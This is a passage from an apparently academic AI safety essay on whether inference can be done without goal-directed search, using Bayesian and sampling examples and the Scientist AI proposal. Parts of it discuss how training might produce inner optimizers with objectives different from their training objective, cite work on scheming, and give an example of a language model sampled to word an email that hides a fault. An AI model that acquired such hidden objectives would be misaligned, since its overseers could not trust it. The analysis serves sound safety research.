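where $U$ is minus the logarithm of the weight, $h$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is random noise. Without the noise, this is gradient descent. The two programs differ by one term, but the problems they solve can differ hugely in difficulty. For a class of landscapes that are bumpy inside some region and bowl-shaped outside it, Ma and colleagues proved that the number of sampling steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions $d$, if the bumpiness stays fixed. For the hardest landscapes in this class, any optimizer that works by querying the height and slopes at chosen points needs at least on the order of

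$$\left(\frac{LR^2}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/2}$$

queries to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest point. Here $R$ is the radius of the bumpy region and $L$ limits how sharply the slope can change. If $LR^2/\epsilon$ is 4, this is $2^d$. Going from 10 dimensions to 100 then raises the optimizer's bound from about a thousand to about $10^{30}$, while the sampler's number of steps grows only a little more than tenfold.

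The proof places the lowest point in one of exponentially many small pockets. An optimizer fails if it misses that pocket, but a sampler that misses it loses little accuracy, because such a small pocket contains very little of the total probability. A good sampler therefore need not find the best candidate along the way. But optimization is faster in landscapes with a single bowl, and in bumpy ones the computation a sampler needs grows exponentially with $LR^2$.

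Raising each weight to a power $\beta$ and sampling from the result can also turn a sampler gradually into an optimizer as $\beta$ grows. With weights of 1 and 3, $\beta = 2$ gives 1 and 9, so the program spends 90 per cent of its time in the heavy state. At $\beta = 5$ the weights are 1 and 243, and the share is 99.6 per cent. Simulated annealing, one of Demski's examples of selection, uses this method. Ma and colleagues show that it doesn't make optimization fast in their hard landscapes, because $\beta$ has to grow with the number of dimensions and sampling then takes exponentially long too.

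The distinction also applies to networks that learn to sample. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the Scientist AI could use generative flow networks, which developers train to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. For inference, a theory's reward would be its posterior weight. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward and can converge on any one good solution while ignoring the rest. At that point, researchers had used the method only for theories in particular domains, with descriptions short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

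An advocate of learned search could reasonably object that Metropolis sampling is only as good as its proposals. Metropolis and colleagues had to choose the maximum size of a move carefully, because the program rejects most large moves and makes little progress with small ones. Nobody would discover a new theory of disease by changing random letters in an old one. Someone or something has to come up with hypotheses worth weighing, and that could well involve search. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this by leaving proposals to the Scientist AI's generator. In their 2026 version, the network that assigns the probabilities averages over a small sample of the proposed statements. General samplers show that a system can weigh hypotheses without picking one, but not that a system that has to produce its own hypotheses can do without search altogether.

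### One regression, several algorithms

Regression is a different case, because a procedure that searches and one that doesn't can give the same answer. Suppose the engineers run the machine with loads of 1 and 2 tonnes and measure vibrations of 2 and 3 millimetres. They assume vibration equals a slope $w$ times the load, plus noise with variance 1. Before the test, their probabilities for $w$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

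For this model, Bayes' rule reduces to a few sums. The precision of the posterior, which is one divided by its variance, is $1 + 1^2 + 2^2 = 6$. Its mean is

$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3}{6} = \frac{8}{6} \approx 1.333.$$

At a load of 3 tonnes, the predicted vibration is therefore 3 × 1.333 = 4.0. The variance of the prediction is $3^2/6 + 1 = 2.5$. The first term comes from uncertainty about the slope and the second from the noise. This calculation doesn't involve trying out different slopes or comparing them.

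Gradient descent reaches the same slope by trial and correction. It starts from a loss that measures how badly a slope fits the readings and the prior,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2 - w)^2 + (3 - 2w)^2 + w^2\right].$$

Richardson (2022) derives squared errors like the first two terms from the assumption of bell-shaped noise in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, and the final term corresponds to a bell-shaped prior. The gradient of the loss is $6w - 8$. Starting at zero and moving against this gradient with a step size of 0.1, the program gets 0.8, then 1.12, then 1.248. Each step removes 60 per cent of the remaining error, so after ten steps the slope is within 0.0002 of 1.333, and the prediction at 3 tonnes is 4.000 to three decimal places.

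A program could also take the readings one at a time. After the first, its best estimate of the slope is 1, so it predicts a vibration of 2 for the second load. The actual reading is 3, so it adds a third of the error to the slope, giving 1.333. Another program could skip the slope and add half of the first reading to the second: 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 3 = 4.0. The same formula gives those multipliers from the two test loads and the new one, so they do not depend on the readings.

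A researcher who saw only the loads, the readings and the prediction of 4.0 couldn't tell which program had made the prediction. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network would be a learned optimizer if it internally ran gradient descent on an explicitly represented loss, but not if it computed 8/6 directly.

However, a network's errors can reveal which method it uses. If it has room for only three steps of gradient descent, it will predict 3.744 instead of 4.0. The errors are worse with larger loads. If the engineers had measured the same vibrations at 2 and 4 tonnes, the direct formula would give a slope of 16/21, or 0.762. Gradient descent with the old step size would give 1.6, −0.16 and 1.776, moving further from the answer at each step. Researchers who want to know which method a transformer has learned can therefore study its errors on unusual data as well as its internal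 workings.

Gradient descent on this loss gives the network only a slope, with no measure of how uncertain that slope is. Treating the slope as certain would give the prediction at 3 tonnes a variance of 1 rather than 2.5. If the machine breaks when vibration exceeds 6 millimetres, the calculated probability of a breakdown would then be about 2 per cent, when the correct figure is about 10 per cent. To get the right answer, the program has to recover the posterior precision, for example by measuring how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Finding the best hypothesis is thus only part of Bayesian inference, even in a problem where the best slope and the average slope are the same.

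Regression is less general than the other two methods because it assumes a particular form of relationship. But it accepts any set of readings, and with many variables it still means solving simultaneous equations, which Vendrov thought it strange to call search. Neither the direct method nor gradient descent depends on what the prediction will cause. Gradient descent does search, but its objective contains only the recorded data and the prior, so the search isn't directed at causing or preventing a breakdown of the machine.

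### Whether a classifier has preferences

People designed the algorithms in these examples, but a network's algorithm comes from training, so its training objective might introduce a preference. Bengio and colleagues use Richardson's account of where the logarithmic penalty comes from to deny that the penalty makes a classifier goal-directed.

Richardson uses diagrams in which arrows carry probability tables and each table has a level of confidence. The tables may contradict one another, and their inconsistency is the smallest total mismatch with them that any single probability distribution can achieve. If someone believes a machine will fail with probability 0.6 and then sees it fail, the inconsistency is exactly $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51. If the believed probability had been 0.01, the inconsistency would have been about 4.61. When the modeller treats a set of labelled examples as certain,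 the inconsistency is the average logarithmic penalty minus a constant that depends only on the data. Training with this penalty therefore amounts to reducing the conflict between predictions and records, and no one has to decide which outcomes are desirable.

The contrast with a classifier that counts one class double becomes clear from the original factory example, where the correct probability of failure was 0.60. If missed failures count twice, the average penalty is

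$$-1.2 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1 - p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. The classifier now reports 0.75 for machines that fail 60 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues count this as a preference because the extra weight is an arbitrary choice between one class and the other.

The argument supports the claim about the standard penalty, but the distinction it draws is less sharp than it looks. Counting failures double has the same effect as doubling the prior odds of failure from 3:2 to 3:1. An engineer who believed that the training records contained only half as many failures as they should, relative to successes, would call 0.75 the unbiased answer. Richardson's central claim is that choosing a loss amounts to choosing a model of the situation, and he derives accuracy and squared error from inconsistency as well. So whether the extra weight on failures expresses a preference or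 a belief depends on why the developers added it, and nobody could discover that from the classifier's learned parameters.

Even if the classifier's bias is a preference, it doesn't make the classifier goal-directed in the sense that matters for safety. The classifier outputs 0.75 because of how its developers scored past errors. It doesn't choose that number by predicting how the managers will respond to it. The bias could still do harm, perhaps through needless shutdowns, but it would do so in the same way each time, however people responded.

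A larger gap is that the trained network might still acquire an objective different from its training objective. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise this. They describe a network with random initial weights as lacking coherent goals and an ideal, disinterested scientist as lacking preferences. The difficulty they identify is that training might give the network goals on the way from the first state to the second. Sum-product, Metropolis sampling and the regression formula show that the endpoint is possible, but they don't establish whether a network acquires goals during training.

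### Predicting agents without being one

Defenders of this view must also answer Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a network able to predict agents could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. Bengio and colleagues (2026) reply that predicting what agents do, and what follows from it, is different from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. A posterior can give weight to the hypothesis that a malicious agent produced some of the data. But conditioning on evidence does not give the posterior an objective concerning its own outputs, so modeling the agent does not make it an agent.

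Let $X_1$ be whether a manager wants to hide a fault, $X_2$ whether he deletes the log and $X_3$ whether an auditor finds a gap in the records. The message-passing calculation is the same as for the bearing. The program could conclude that the manager probably deleted the log to avoid an inspection, but it would not have that goal itself. In a richer model, the table for $X_2$ might come from a program that searches through the manager's options. The inference procedure would then contain a search, but the option selected by that search would be a prediction about the manager, and the outer calculation would still add up probabilities.

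The separation is less clear when the system's output is an action. A language model that assigns accurate probabilities to the next word of a manager's email has no preference about what the email says. If someone samples words from those probabilities and sends the result, the email may be worded to hide a fault, because the manager would have worded it that way. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a language model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed. Fornasiere and colleagues restrict that claim to the model as a predictor of its training text. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that training a model to imitate human writing leads it to imitate human drives.

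Their remedy is to change what the network predicts. Before training, they would rewrite most text as a record of who said what, so that "the machine is safe" becomes "the manager wrote that the machine is safe". Whether the machine is safe becomes a separate, unobserved variable, and the network has to estimate its probability. An email full of the manager's aims is then evidence about the manager. The argument that inference is not search is therefore stronger for a system that reports probabilities of facts than for one that continues human text. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but haven't yet supplied a finished algorithm for it.

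Their reply about inner optimizers, that the dangerous pattern of errors would be very rare, rests on a formal result. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \leq C \times R.$$

They group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the weights are random, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect $R$ to be tiny because causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors that all underestimate harm on the queries that matter. They expect $C$ to be modest because nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its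 answers.

The theorem holds if its assumptions do, but the compression argument gives reason to doubt that $R$ is tiny. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a thousand independent errors all pointed the same way, but a single short routine with the wrong objective could produce a thousand errors that do. If short programs correspond to many more settings of the weights, such a routine may not be so rare. The paper allows for something like this, noting that its estimate of rarity can fail if harmful deviations line up with the directions in which many settings of the weights have nearly the same loss. How much safety the rarity argument provides therefore depends on how common such routines are among networks that predict about equally well, which cannot be determined from the theorem or the hand-worked algorithms.

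## The case that inference and optimization cannot be separated

Changing one operation turns sum-product into a search for the best explanation, and removing one noise term turns a sampler into gradient descent. Such small differences give some reason to doubt that inference and optimization are separate activities. Perhaps every inference procedure already optimizes something, and anyone with a good one could easily turn it into an optimizer. If so, knowing that a network only does inference isn't very reassuring.

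### The posterior as an optimum

Statisticians often approximate posteriors by optimizing. In variational inference, they choose a family of candidate probability distributions and search it for the one closest to the posterior (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, *Variational Inference*, 2016). A program that does this fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer almost word for word.

The method depends on an identity. Let $q$ be any distribution over hypotheses $h$, and let $D$ be the data. Then

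$$\ln P(D) = \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{q(h)} \;+\; \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{q(h)}{P(h \mid D)}.$$

The left side is the log evidence, the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The first sum can therefore never exceed the log evidence, so statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. Since the log evidence doesn't depend on $q$, raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Besides $q$, the bound contains only priors and likelihoods, so a program can raise it without computing the denominator.

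For the three theories of the vibrating machine, the log evidence is ln 0.20, or −1.61:

| Probabilities that $q$ gives the three theories | Lower bound | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (only the most probable theory) | −2.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 (the priors) | −1.64 | 0.03 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 (the posterior) | −1.61 | 0 |

So the posterior is the unique optimum of an objective. The bound is the average log of prior times likelihood plus the entropy of $q$, which measures how spread out $q$ is. Without the entropy term, the optimal $q$ would put all its probability on the first theory. Computing a posterior and picking the most probable theory are therefore optimization problems that differ only by the entropy term.

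This description extends to message passing, the clearest example of inference without search. Physicists reverse the sign of the lower bound and call it a free energy. Minimising it over all distributions is infeasible for a large system, because storing even one distribution takes exponential memory. The Bethe free energy is an approximation that uses only beliefs about single variables and small groups of linked variables. It adds the free energies of the groups and subtracts the overlaps, so each variable counts once. Yedidia and colleagues proved that when sum-product's messages stop changing and its beliefs are all positive, those beliefs are a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, meaning that no small permitted change has a first-order effect on it. Conversely, any stationary point with all-positive beliefs corresponds to a set of messages that sum-product leaves unchanged.

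However, the theorem describes where the program stops and gives little information about how it gets there. Yedidia and colleagues emphasise that sum-product doesn't lower the Bethe free energy at every step, and that its beliefs usually contradict one another until the messages settle. According to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), each update sets one gradient to zero while holding everything else fixed, which often lowers the free energy but isn't gradient descent. Heskes, in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation*, showed that every stable stopping point is a local minimum, but that some minima are unstable, so the messages move away from them. Other programs, which are slower but always converge, minimise the Bethe free energy directly. They represent an objective and search for what scores well on it, whereas sum-product never calculates its free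 energy.

It is also very easy for an output to be the optimum of some function. Given $a$ and $b$, an adding machine outputs the value of $y$ that minimises $(y - a - b)^2$, but nobody would conclude from this that it is searching.

Even when a program represents the variational objective, that objective contains only priors, likelihoods and $q$. It is therefore about fit to the evidence, like the Metropolis program's scores.

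The approximate version raises one difficulty for Bengio and colleagues, who rely on each query having exactly one correct probability. Yedidia and colleagues consider four two-state variables, each of which tends to match the other three. By symmetry, the correct probability for every variable is 0.5. Sum-product gives that answer when the tendency is weak. When it is strong enough, 0.5 becomes unstable and two other answers appear, one favoring each state. The starting messages determine which one the program reports. Approximate inference can therefore leave a choice of answers where exact inference leaves none. Nothing in sum-product favors either answer, but a learned procedure might favor one.

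### Temperature, and samplers trained by reinforcement learning

Raising the power $\beta$ gradually turns a sampler into an optimizer. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, and a program picks each with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, it picks the best one 66.5 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3 per cent at $\beta = 5$. Physicists call $1/\beta$ the temperature. If the score is the log of prior times likelihood, the program samples exactly from the posterior at $\beta = 1$ and approaches pure optimization as $\beta$ grows, so inference and optimization differ only in the value of $\beta$.

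At every setting in between, the program's probabilities also maximize an objective, the average score plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy. At $\beta = 1$, always picking the best candidate gives 3.00. Picking at random gives 2 plus an entropy of 1.10, or 3.10. The program's own probabilities give 3.41, the highest possible value.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, turn this observation into a training method. Suppose the vibration could come from a worn bearing, a slipping belt or both, and that these three explanations are equally probable given the evidence. The network builds an explanation by naming one fault, then either stopping or adding the other. These choices can be pictured as channels that carry three litres of water, one to each finished explanation. If the water splits evenly at the start, 1.5 litres go to "bearing" and 1.5 to "belt". From "bearing", one litre goes to "bearing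 only" and half a litre to "both", and the flow from "belt" divides the same way. The network follows each branch with probability proportional to its flow, so it starts with the bearing half the time and then stops with probability 2/3. It produces each explanation a third of the time. In a real problem, training adjusts the network until the flow into every partial object equals the flow out, and the flow into every finished object equals its reward.

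This looks a lot like reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, or rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward, and the entropy-regularized kind also adds a bonus for keeping choices random. Applied directly to the faults, the entropy-regularized kind gives the wrong answer. Two routes lead to "both", so it comes out half the time, and the other two explanations come out a quarter of the time each. The researchers who introduced GFlowNets had concluded that the two methods are equivalent only when each object has a single route.

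Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, refuted this. Their correction adds to each step's reward the logarithm of the probability that a backward walk from the finished object would take that step. From "both", a backward walk could remove either fault, so each route gets an extra ln ½. That halves the weight of each route, and the total comes out right. They proved that with this correction, a fixed rule for the backward walk and an entropy bonus of the right size, the best reinforcement-learning policy is identical to the GFlowNet's. They also proved that any policy $\pi$ has the value

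$$V^{\pi} = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q^{\pi} \,\|\, P_B),$$

where $Z$ is the total reward of all finished objects, $q^\pi$ is the policy's distribution over routes and $P_B$ is the desired one. This is the variational identity again. The value that the learner maximises is the lower bound, and $\ln Z$ is the log evidence.

In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extended the result to rewards received at intermediate steps and showed that a widely used GFlowNet training objective is equivalent to an established reinforcement-learning algorithm. In their version, the weight on the entropy bonus is the temperature. Tiapkin and colleagues applied the equivalence in practice by using a reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a sampler of small molecules, on a problem with about $10^{16}$ states. The algorithm found more distinct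 groups of high-reward molecules than three methods designed for GFlowNets.

Lowering the temperature turns such a sampler into an optimizer. *Let the Flows Tell* (2023) applies GFlowNets to graph optimization problems and shows that as the temperature approaches zero, a perfectly trained network samples only optimal solutions, each with equal probability. In their 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues themselves say that changing the temperature, together with other methods, can turn GFlowNets into approximate combinatorial optimizers.

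These results seriously undermine the view that sampling and maximising reward belong to two kinds of machine, but they don't imply that a sampler has goals for the world. When a GFlowNet samples theories, its reward is a theory's posterior weight, its actions add pieces to a theory, and its environment is a set of half-finished theories. Bengio and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner changes the world to raise its reward, while their system would change only its own parameters, using a fixed dataset. The same algorithm would have a goal for the world if its reward were the factory's profits, so we have to examine the reward as well as the algorithm to tell whether a system is goal-directed.

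Training also constrains the temperature. At $\beta = 5$, the first theory of the vibration would get 62 per cent of the probability instead of 40, and the predicted chance of failure would drop from 0.60 to 0.38. The average logarithmic penalty would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, so training on that penalty pushes the network back toward $\beta = 1$. After training, though, a developer can still sample at a lower temperature, so the difference between inference and optimization can depend on how people use the network.

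### When the right answer has to be found

Some inference problems look like search problems. Suppose the machine's controller has a 20-bit setting and displays a code calculated from it, and that only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings produces the displayed code. If all settings were equally probable beforehand, the correct posterior gives that one a probability of 1 and the rest zero. Any system that reports this posterior has found the setting. The same is true of a system that is asked only about single bits, because 20 correct answers give the whole setting. If the code's calculation has no structure to exploit, a system that adds up probabilities is still searching, because its sum has 1,048,576 terms and it has to find the only one that isn't zero.

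In discussing the board game Go, Bengio and colleagues come close to conceding that inference and optimization cannot be separated. Go's nine rules fit on a page of code, but Bengio and colleagues describe optimal play as exact inference from those rules, which they say is computationally infeasible. On this usage, finding the best move in a game counts as inference.

Complexity theory gives a more precise comparison. A problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a setting that is supposed to satisfy a list of constraints. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete one is also in NP itself. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) covers three kinds of query about a network of linked variables, and *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports a result by Dagum and Luby on approximation:

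| Query | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The most probable state of all the variables together | NP-complete |
| The exact probability of one variable | PP-complete |
| An approximate probability of one variable | NP-hard |
| The most probable state of some variables, after summing over the others | NP^PP-complete |

The class PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all settings satisfy the constraints, which means counting solutions rather than finding one. NP^PP contains problems whose proposed solutions one could check quickly given a machine that solves PP problems. For the first, second and fourth queries, the table refers to yes-or-no versions, such as whether the probability exceeds some threshold.

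Counting solutions seems to be harder than finding one. A program that can count solutions can also determine whether any exist. If they do, it can construct one by computing the probability that the first bit is 1, given that all the constraints hold. It sets the bit to 1 if that probability is above zero and to 0 otherwise, then repeats the step for the next bit with the earlier ones fixed. A twenty-bit solution takes twenty of these steps. *Message Passing and Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) draws a stronger conclusion from Toda's theorem, that exact sum-product inference is at least as hard as any problem built from a fixed number of alternating minimisations and maximisations, such as whether a player can force a win within five moves. A machine that computed exact posteriors for every network could therefore plan with modest extra work.

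This is probably the best argument that inference and optimization are inseparable, but it applies to a machine that nobody can build, assuming that some NP problems have no fast solution. A real network will fail to compute the posterior on the hardest queries. If it can't compute the controller's setting, its best output for each bit is 0.5, with an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it can, the penalty falls to nearly zero, so training favours search when the network has enough computation for it.

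The results also don't make inference and optimization identical. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* describes counting as a completely different type of problem from optimization. In *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, Park and Darwiche (2011) found networks on which probabilities and most probable states are both easy to compute, but the mixed query in the last row is still NP-complete and hard to approximate usefully, so being able to sum and maximise separately doesn't guarantee an efficient way to combine them.

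A general inference system will face some queries that it can answer well only by searching for hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues would therefore let the Scientist AI spend extra time on difficult questions, looking for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its answer, somewhat as the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves. A network that learned to do this search internally could well be a learned optimizer under the 2019 definition.

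That search needn't have any reach. In the controller example, the search would score each setting by whether it produces the displayed code, which was fixed before the search began. The answer could still be dangerous, for instance if the 20 bits were a password, but then the danger would come from the person who asked. There is a further risk if the search routine takes its target as an input, as Wentworth expects general-purpose search to do, because another part of the network could then give it a target in the world. The need to find good hypotheses explains why the routine might exist, but not where such a target would come from.

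### Treating action as inference

Active inference, a theory from neurobiology associated with Karl Friston, goes furthest in merging inference and optimization. In ordinary inference, a system changes its beliefs to fit its observations, but in active inference it can also act to make its observations fit its expectations. The theory has no separate reward and treats preferences as prior probabilities, so wanting an outcome means giving a high prior probability to observing it. The system chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, a version of free energy defined over future observations.

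Suppose such a system assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to seeing the factory's machine run and 0.1 to seeing it stand still. The machine will run with probability 0.8 if the system orders a repair and 0.4 if it does nothing. Leaving aside the value of information, the system scores each action by the average log of these priors. Ordering the repair scores 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 = −0.54 and doing nothing scores −1.42, so the system orders the repair. An engineer who wrote down the same 0.9 as a forecast would lower it if the machine stood still.

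The two uses of 0.9 have the same mathematical form, so we couldn't tell from the number alone whether it is a belief or a desire. The difference is whether the system responds to a mismatch between the number and the machine by revising the number, as with a belief, or by acting on the machine, as with a desire.

In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, ask what makes a system an agent. They report a dispute over whether beliefs and desires are fundamentally one kind of expectation, and they treat the two as separate. In their account, an agent needs a posterior over the hidden state of the world, prior preferences over observations, and a mechanism that combines the two to select actions. So even in this framework, a posterior alone doesn't make a system an agent.

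Wilson and colleagues use a simulated maze as their example. The agent can go left or right. One side has cheese and the other a shock, and the agent has to stay on the side it chooses. It can also visit a cue that reveals which side has the cheese. They measure the agent's control by empowerment, the most information its choice of action could carry about its next observation. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, because left and right offer the same chances of cheese and shock and only the cue differs. It falls to 0 bits once the agent has gone left or right, since every action then leads to the same observation. After a visit to the cue it rises to 1.585 bits, or $\log_2 3$, because all three actions have distinct, predictable results.

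They call these levels low, intermediate and high agency. But this form of empowerment depends on what the actions could do, not on what the agent prefers, so an indifferent system in the same position would get the same score. Wilson and colleagues mention a stricter measure that takes preferences into account. An agent that loves cheese would always score zero on it, because there is only one option it would ever choose. Neither measure would help much in deciding whether an inference network has goals.

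The maze also shows that removing preferences might not be enough to keep an inference system from acting on the world. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It goes to the cue because the cue provides one bit of information. A system that was indifferent between cheese and shocks but still selected actions by expected free energy would have the same reason to go. Designers would also have to leave out the mechanism that selects actions, or at least stop it from favoring actions that yield information.

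### Optimizing now or having optimized already

A network that estimates posteriors might be trained on an objective but not optimize for one when it runs. Beren Millidge draws this distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response when a problem arrives, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping from problems to solutions that it learned during training.

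With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution, but an amortized one would still converge on the posterior over solutions implied by its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the problem of making AI safe. The training data contain no such book, so a better model would give a better imitation of present-day people guessing at one. Similarly, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computation, while one that relies on a learned mapping needs millions of games to train on.

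Millidge thinks the difference between direct and amortized optimization matters for safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized system is limited by how well it generalises. If its training data make harmful outputs improbable, more computation should make it safer, and the main risk is that it generalises wrongly. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two methods, as people seem to do when they switch from habit to deliberate planning, and as AlphaGo did by using learned estimates to guide its search.

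A direct optimizer is largely the optimizer of the 2019 definition under a new name. Millidge himself describes the danger of learned optimizers as the possibility that amortized training will produce a direct optimizer inside the network. His account of the alternative is new. Vendrov could say only that training might produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, while Millidge says what such a network would be approximating and how its behaviour should change with more data and computation.

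*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) offers a more exact test, which is whether the network evaluates the objective while it is running. A fully amortized model never does. In one of the paper's examples, such a model solves 1,024 variational inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The model was trained on the variational objective but produces its answers without evaluating it. So even though the posterior is the optimum of an objective, a network that outputs the posterior doesn't necessarily contain an objective.

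Amos also describes semi-amortized models, which make a learned first guess and then improve it by evaluating the objective, usually several times. In the regression example, a network might guess a slope of 1.2 and take one step of gradient descent, reaching 1.28. That is closer to the correct 1.333 than the 1.248 that gradient descent reached in three steps from zero. The share of the network's computation that is search would grow with the number of steps, from none at zero steps to nearly all at thousands, so by this test being an optimizer is a matter of degree. The same network could also search more on some queries than on others, recognising a worn bearing at once but searching for a controller's setting.

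## What a description-length argument can establish

A network that searches on hard queries and recognises the answers to easy ones is only partly an optimizer, so it matters exactly what the pressure for short programs pushes a network towards. Written out in full, the argument from compression to a goal-directed optimizer has five premises:

1. Training favours short programs.
2. The network has to handle many datasets and many queries.
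3. The shortest program that can do this is one general procedure.
4. The shortest such procedure searches.
5. That search scores its candidates by outcomes in the world, not by fit to the evidence.

Premises 1 to 3 support only the conclusion that the network learns a general procedure, which could be the sum-product algorithm. Adding premise 4 supports the conclusion that the network learns an optimizer, but concluding that the optimizer is goal-directed also requires premise 5.

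Premise 2 is true by design for a network like the Scientist AI's inference machine. Premise 1 depends on what "short" means. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, distinguishes the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python from the number of weights the algorithm takes up. He finds it easier to see why training would favour algorithms that use few weights, because the weights they leave free can improve performance elsewhere. The two measures are probably correlated, but a loop that takes one line of Python may fill several layers of a transformer. The program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Theorists often ignore this because translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but Carlsmith isn't sure when that number is safe to ignore.

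### Best elements and averages

Whether premise 4 holds depends on what the network has to output. The best chess move is defined as the highest-scoring member of a set, while a posterior predictive is defined as a sum over hypotheses, with no reference to a best one.

Suppose a programmer writes the shortest possible programs for chess and for general inference, regardless of how long they take to run. The chess program goes through every possible continuation and returns the move with the best guaranteed result. The inference program goes through every hypothesis and averages their predictions, weighting each by its prior times its likelihood. Both programs take only a few lines, and the inference program never compares two hypotheses. So if description length were all that counted, the shortest general inference procedure would probably sum over all hypotheses rather than search for the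 best one. A program that kept only the best hypothesis would differ by about one operation, and which of the two was shorter could depend on the programming language.

An exhaustive sum for a machine with 300 parts has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ terms, far too many to compute. A real network therefore needs shortcuts, and some shortcuts involve search. If the network uses search for this reason, the cause is limited computation rather than pressure for short programs. Hubinger and colleagues expected limits on computation to work against learned optimizers. That may be right when the alternative to search is a set of tuned heuristics, but it is wrong when the alternative is an exhaustive sum.

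Defining a target doesn't determine how a program reaches it. A formula gives the best-fitting slope in a regression without comparing any slopes. Chess programs can also play strongly without explicit look-ahead. In the forum discussion of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, one participant put the chess program AlphaZero at about International Master level without its tree search, which is well above most human players, though he suspected that the network did some searching internally.

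Searching for the single best hypothesis gives nearly the right prediction when the posterior is concentrated. If one hypothesis has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, a program that finds it and ignores the rest makes a prediction that is off by at most $\varepsilon$. In the example of the vibrating machine with three theories, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, and the prediction is off by the full 0.6. The controller's displayed code allows only one setting, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the prediction has no error.

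A concentrated posterior requires search only if its most probable hypothesis is hard to find. Consider a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with an eight-digit secret code and six possible values for each digit, giving 1,679,616 possible codes. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct regardless of place. The number in the right place is a sum of eight yes-or-no terms, so each guess gives one linear equation about the code. About fifty random guesses will usually give enough equations to solve for the code by elimination. Ten guesses give far too few equations for this, although the replies may already have ruled out nearly every code. A program might then have to test codes against the replies until it found one that fitted. Whether inference needs search can therefore depend on the amount of data, even when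 the rules stay the same.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about the shortest procedure, but a network with limited computation may well search on some queries. On those queries, it would search over hypotheses and score them by how well they fit the evidence.

### What next-token training compresses

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects ordinary prediction training directly to simplicity. The paper studies how a network learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Its main result is that the usual loss for predicting the next item in a sequence equals the length of a prequential code, a way of compressing data by predicting it step by step.

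Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain prequential coding as communication between Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice has seven weekly reports on whether a machine failed and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree on a rule for predicting each report from the earlier ones. If the rule gave probability $p$ to what happened, Alice needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that report. Both then update their model in the same way. By the end, Bob has both the reports and the trained model, although Alice never sent him the model.

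Let the rule be that after $n$ weeks without a failure, the probability of another such week is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If the machine never fails, the seven predictions multiply to

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac45 \times \tfrac56 \times \tfrac67 \times \tfrac78 = \tfrac18,$$

so Alice sends 3 bits in total. Without learning, she would have needed 7. By the end, the rule gives a probability of 8/9 to another week without failure. If Alice and Bob had used that model from the start, the reports would have taken only 1.19 bits. The other 1.81 bits are the cost of learning the model.

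Elmoznino and colleagues treat this extra cost as an estimate of the model's complexity. Let $D$ be a dataset of $N$ items, $M$ the final model, and $p_n$ the probability that the learner gave to item $n$ before seeing it. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, then

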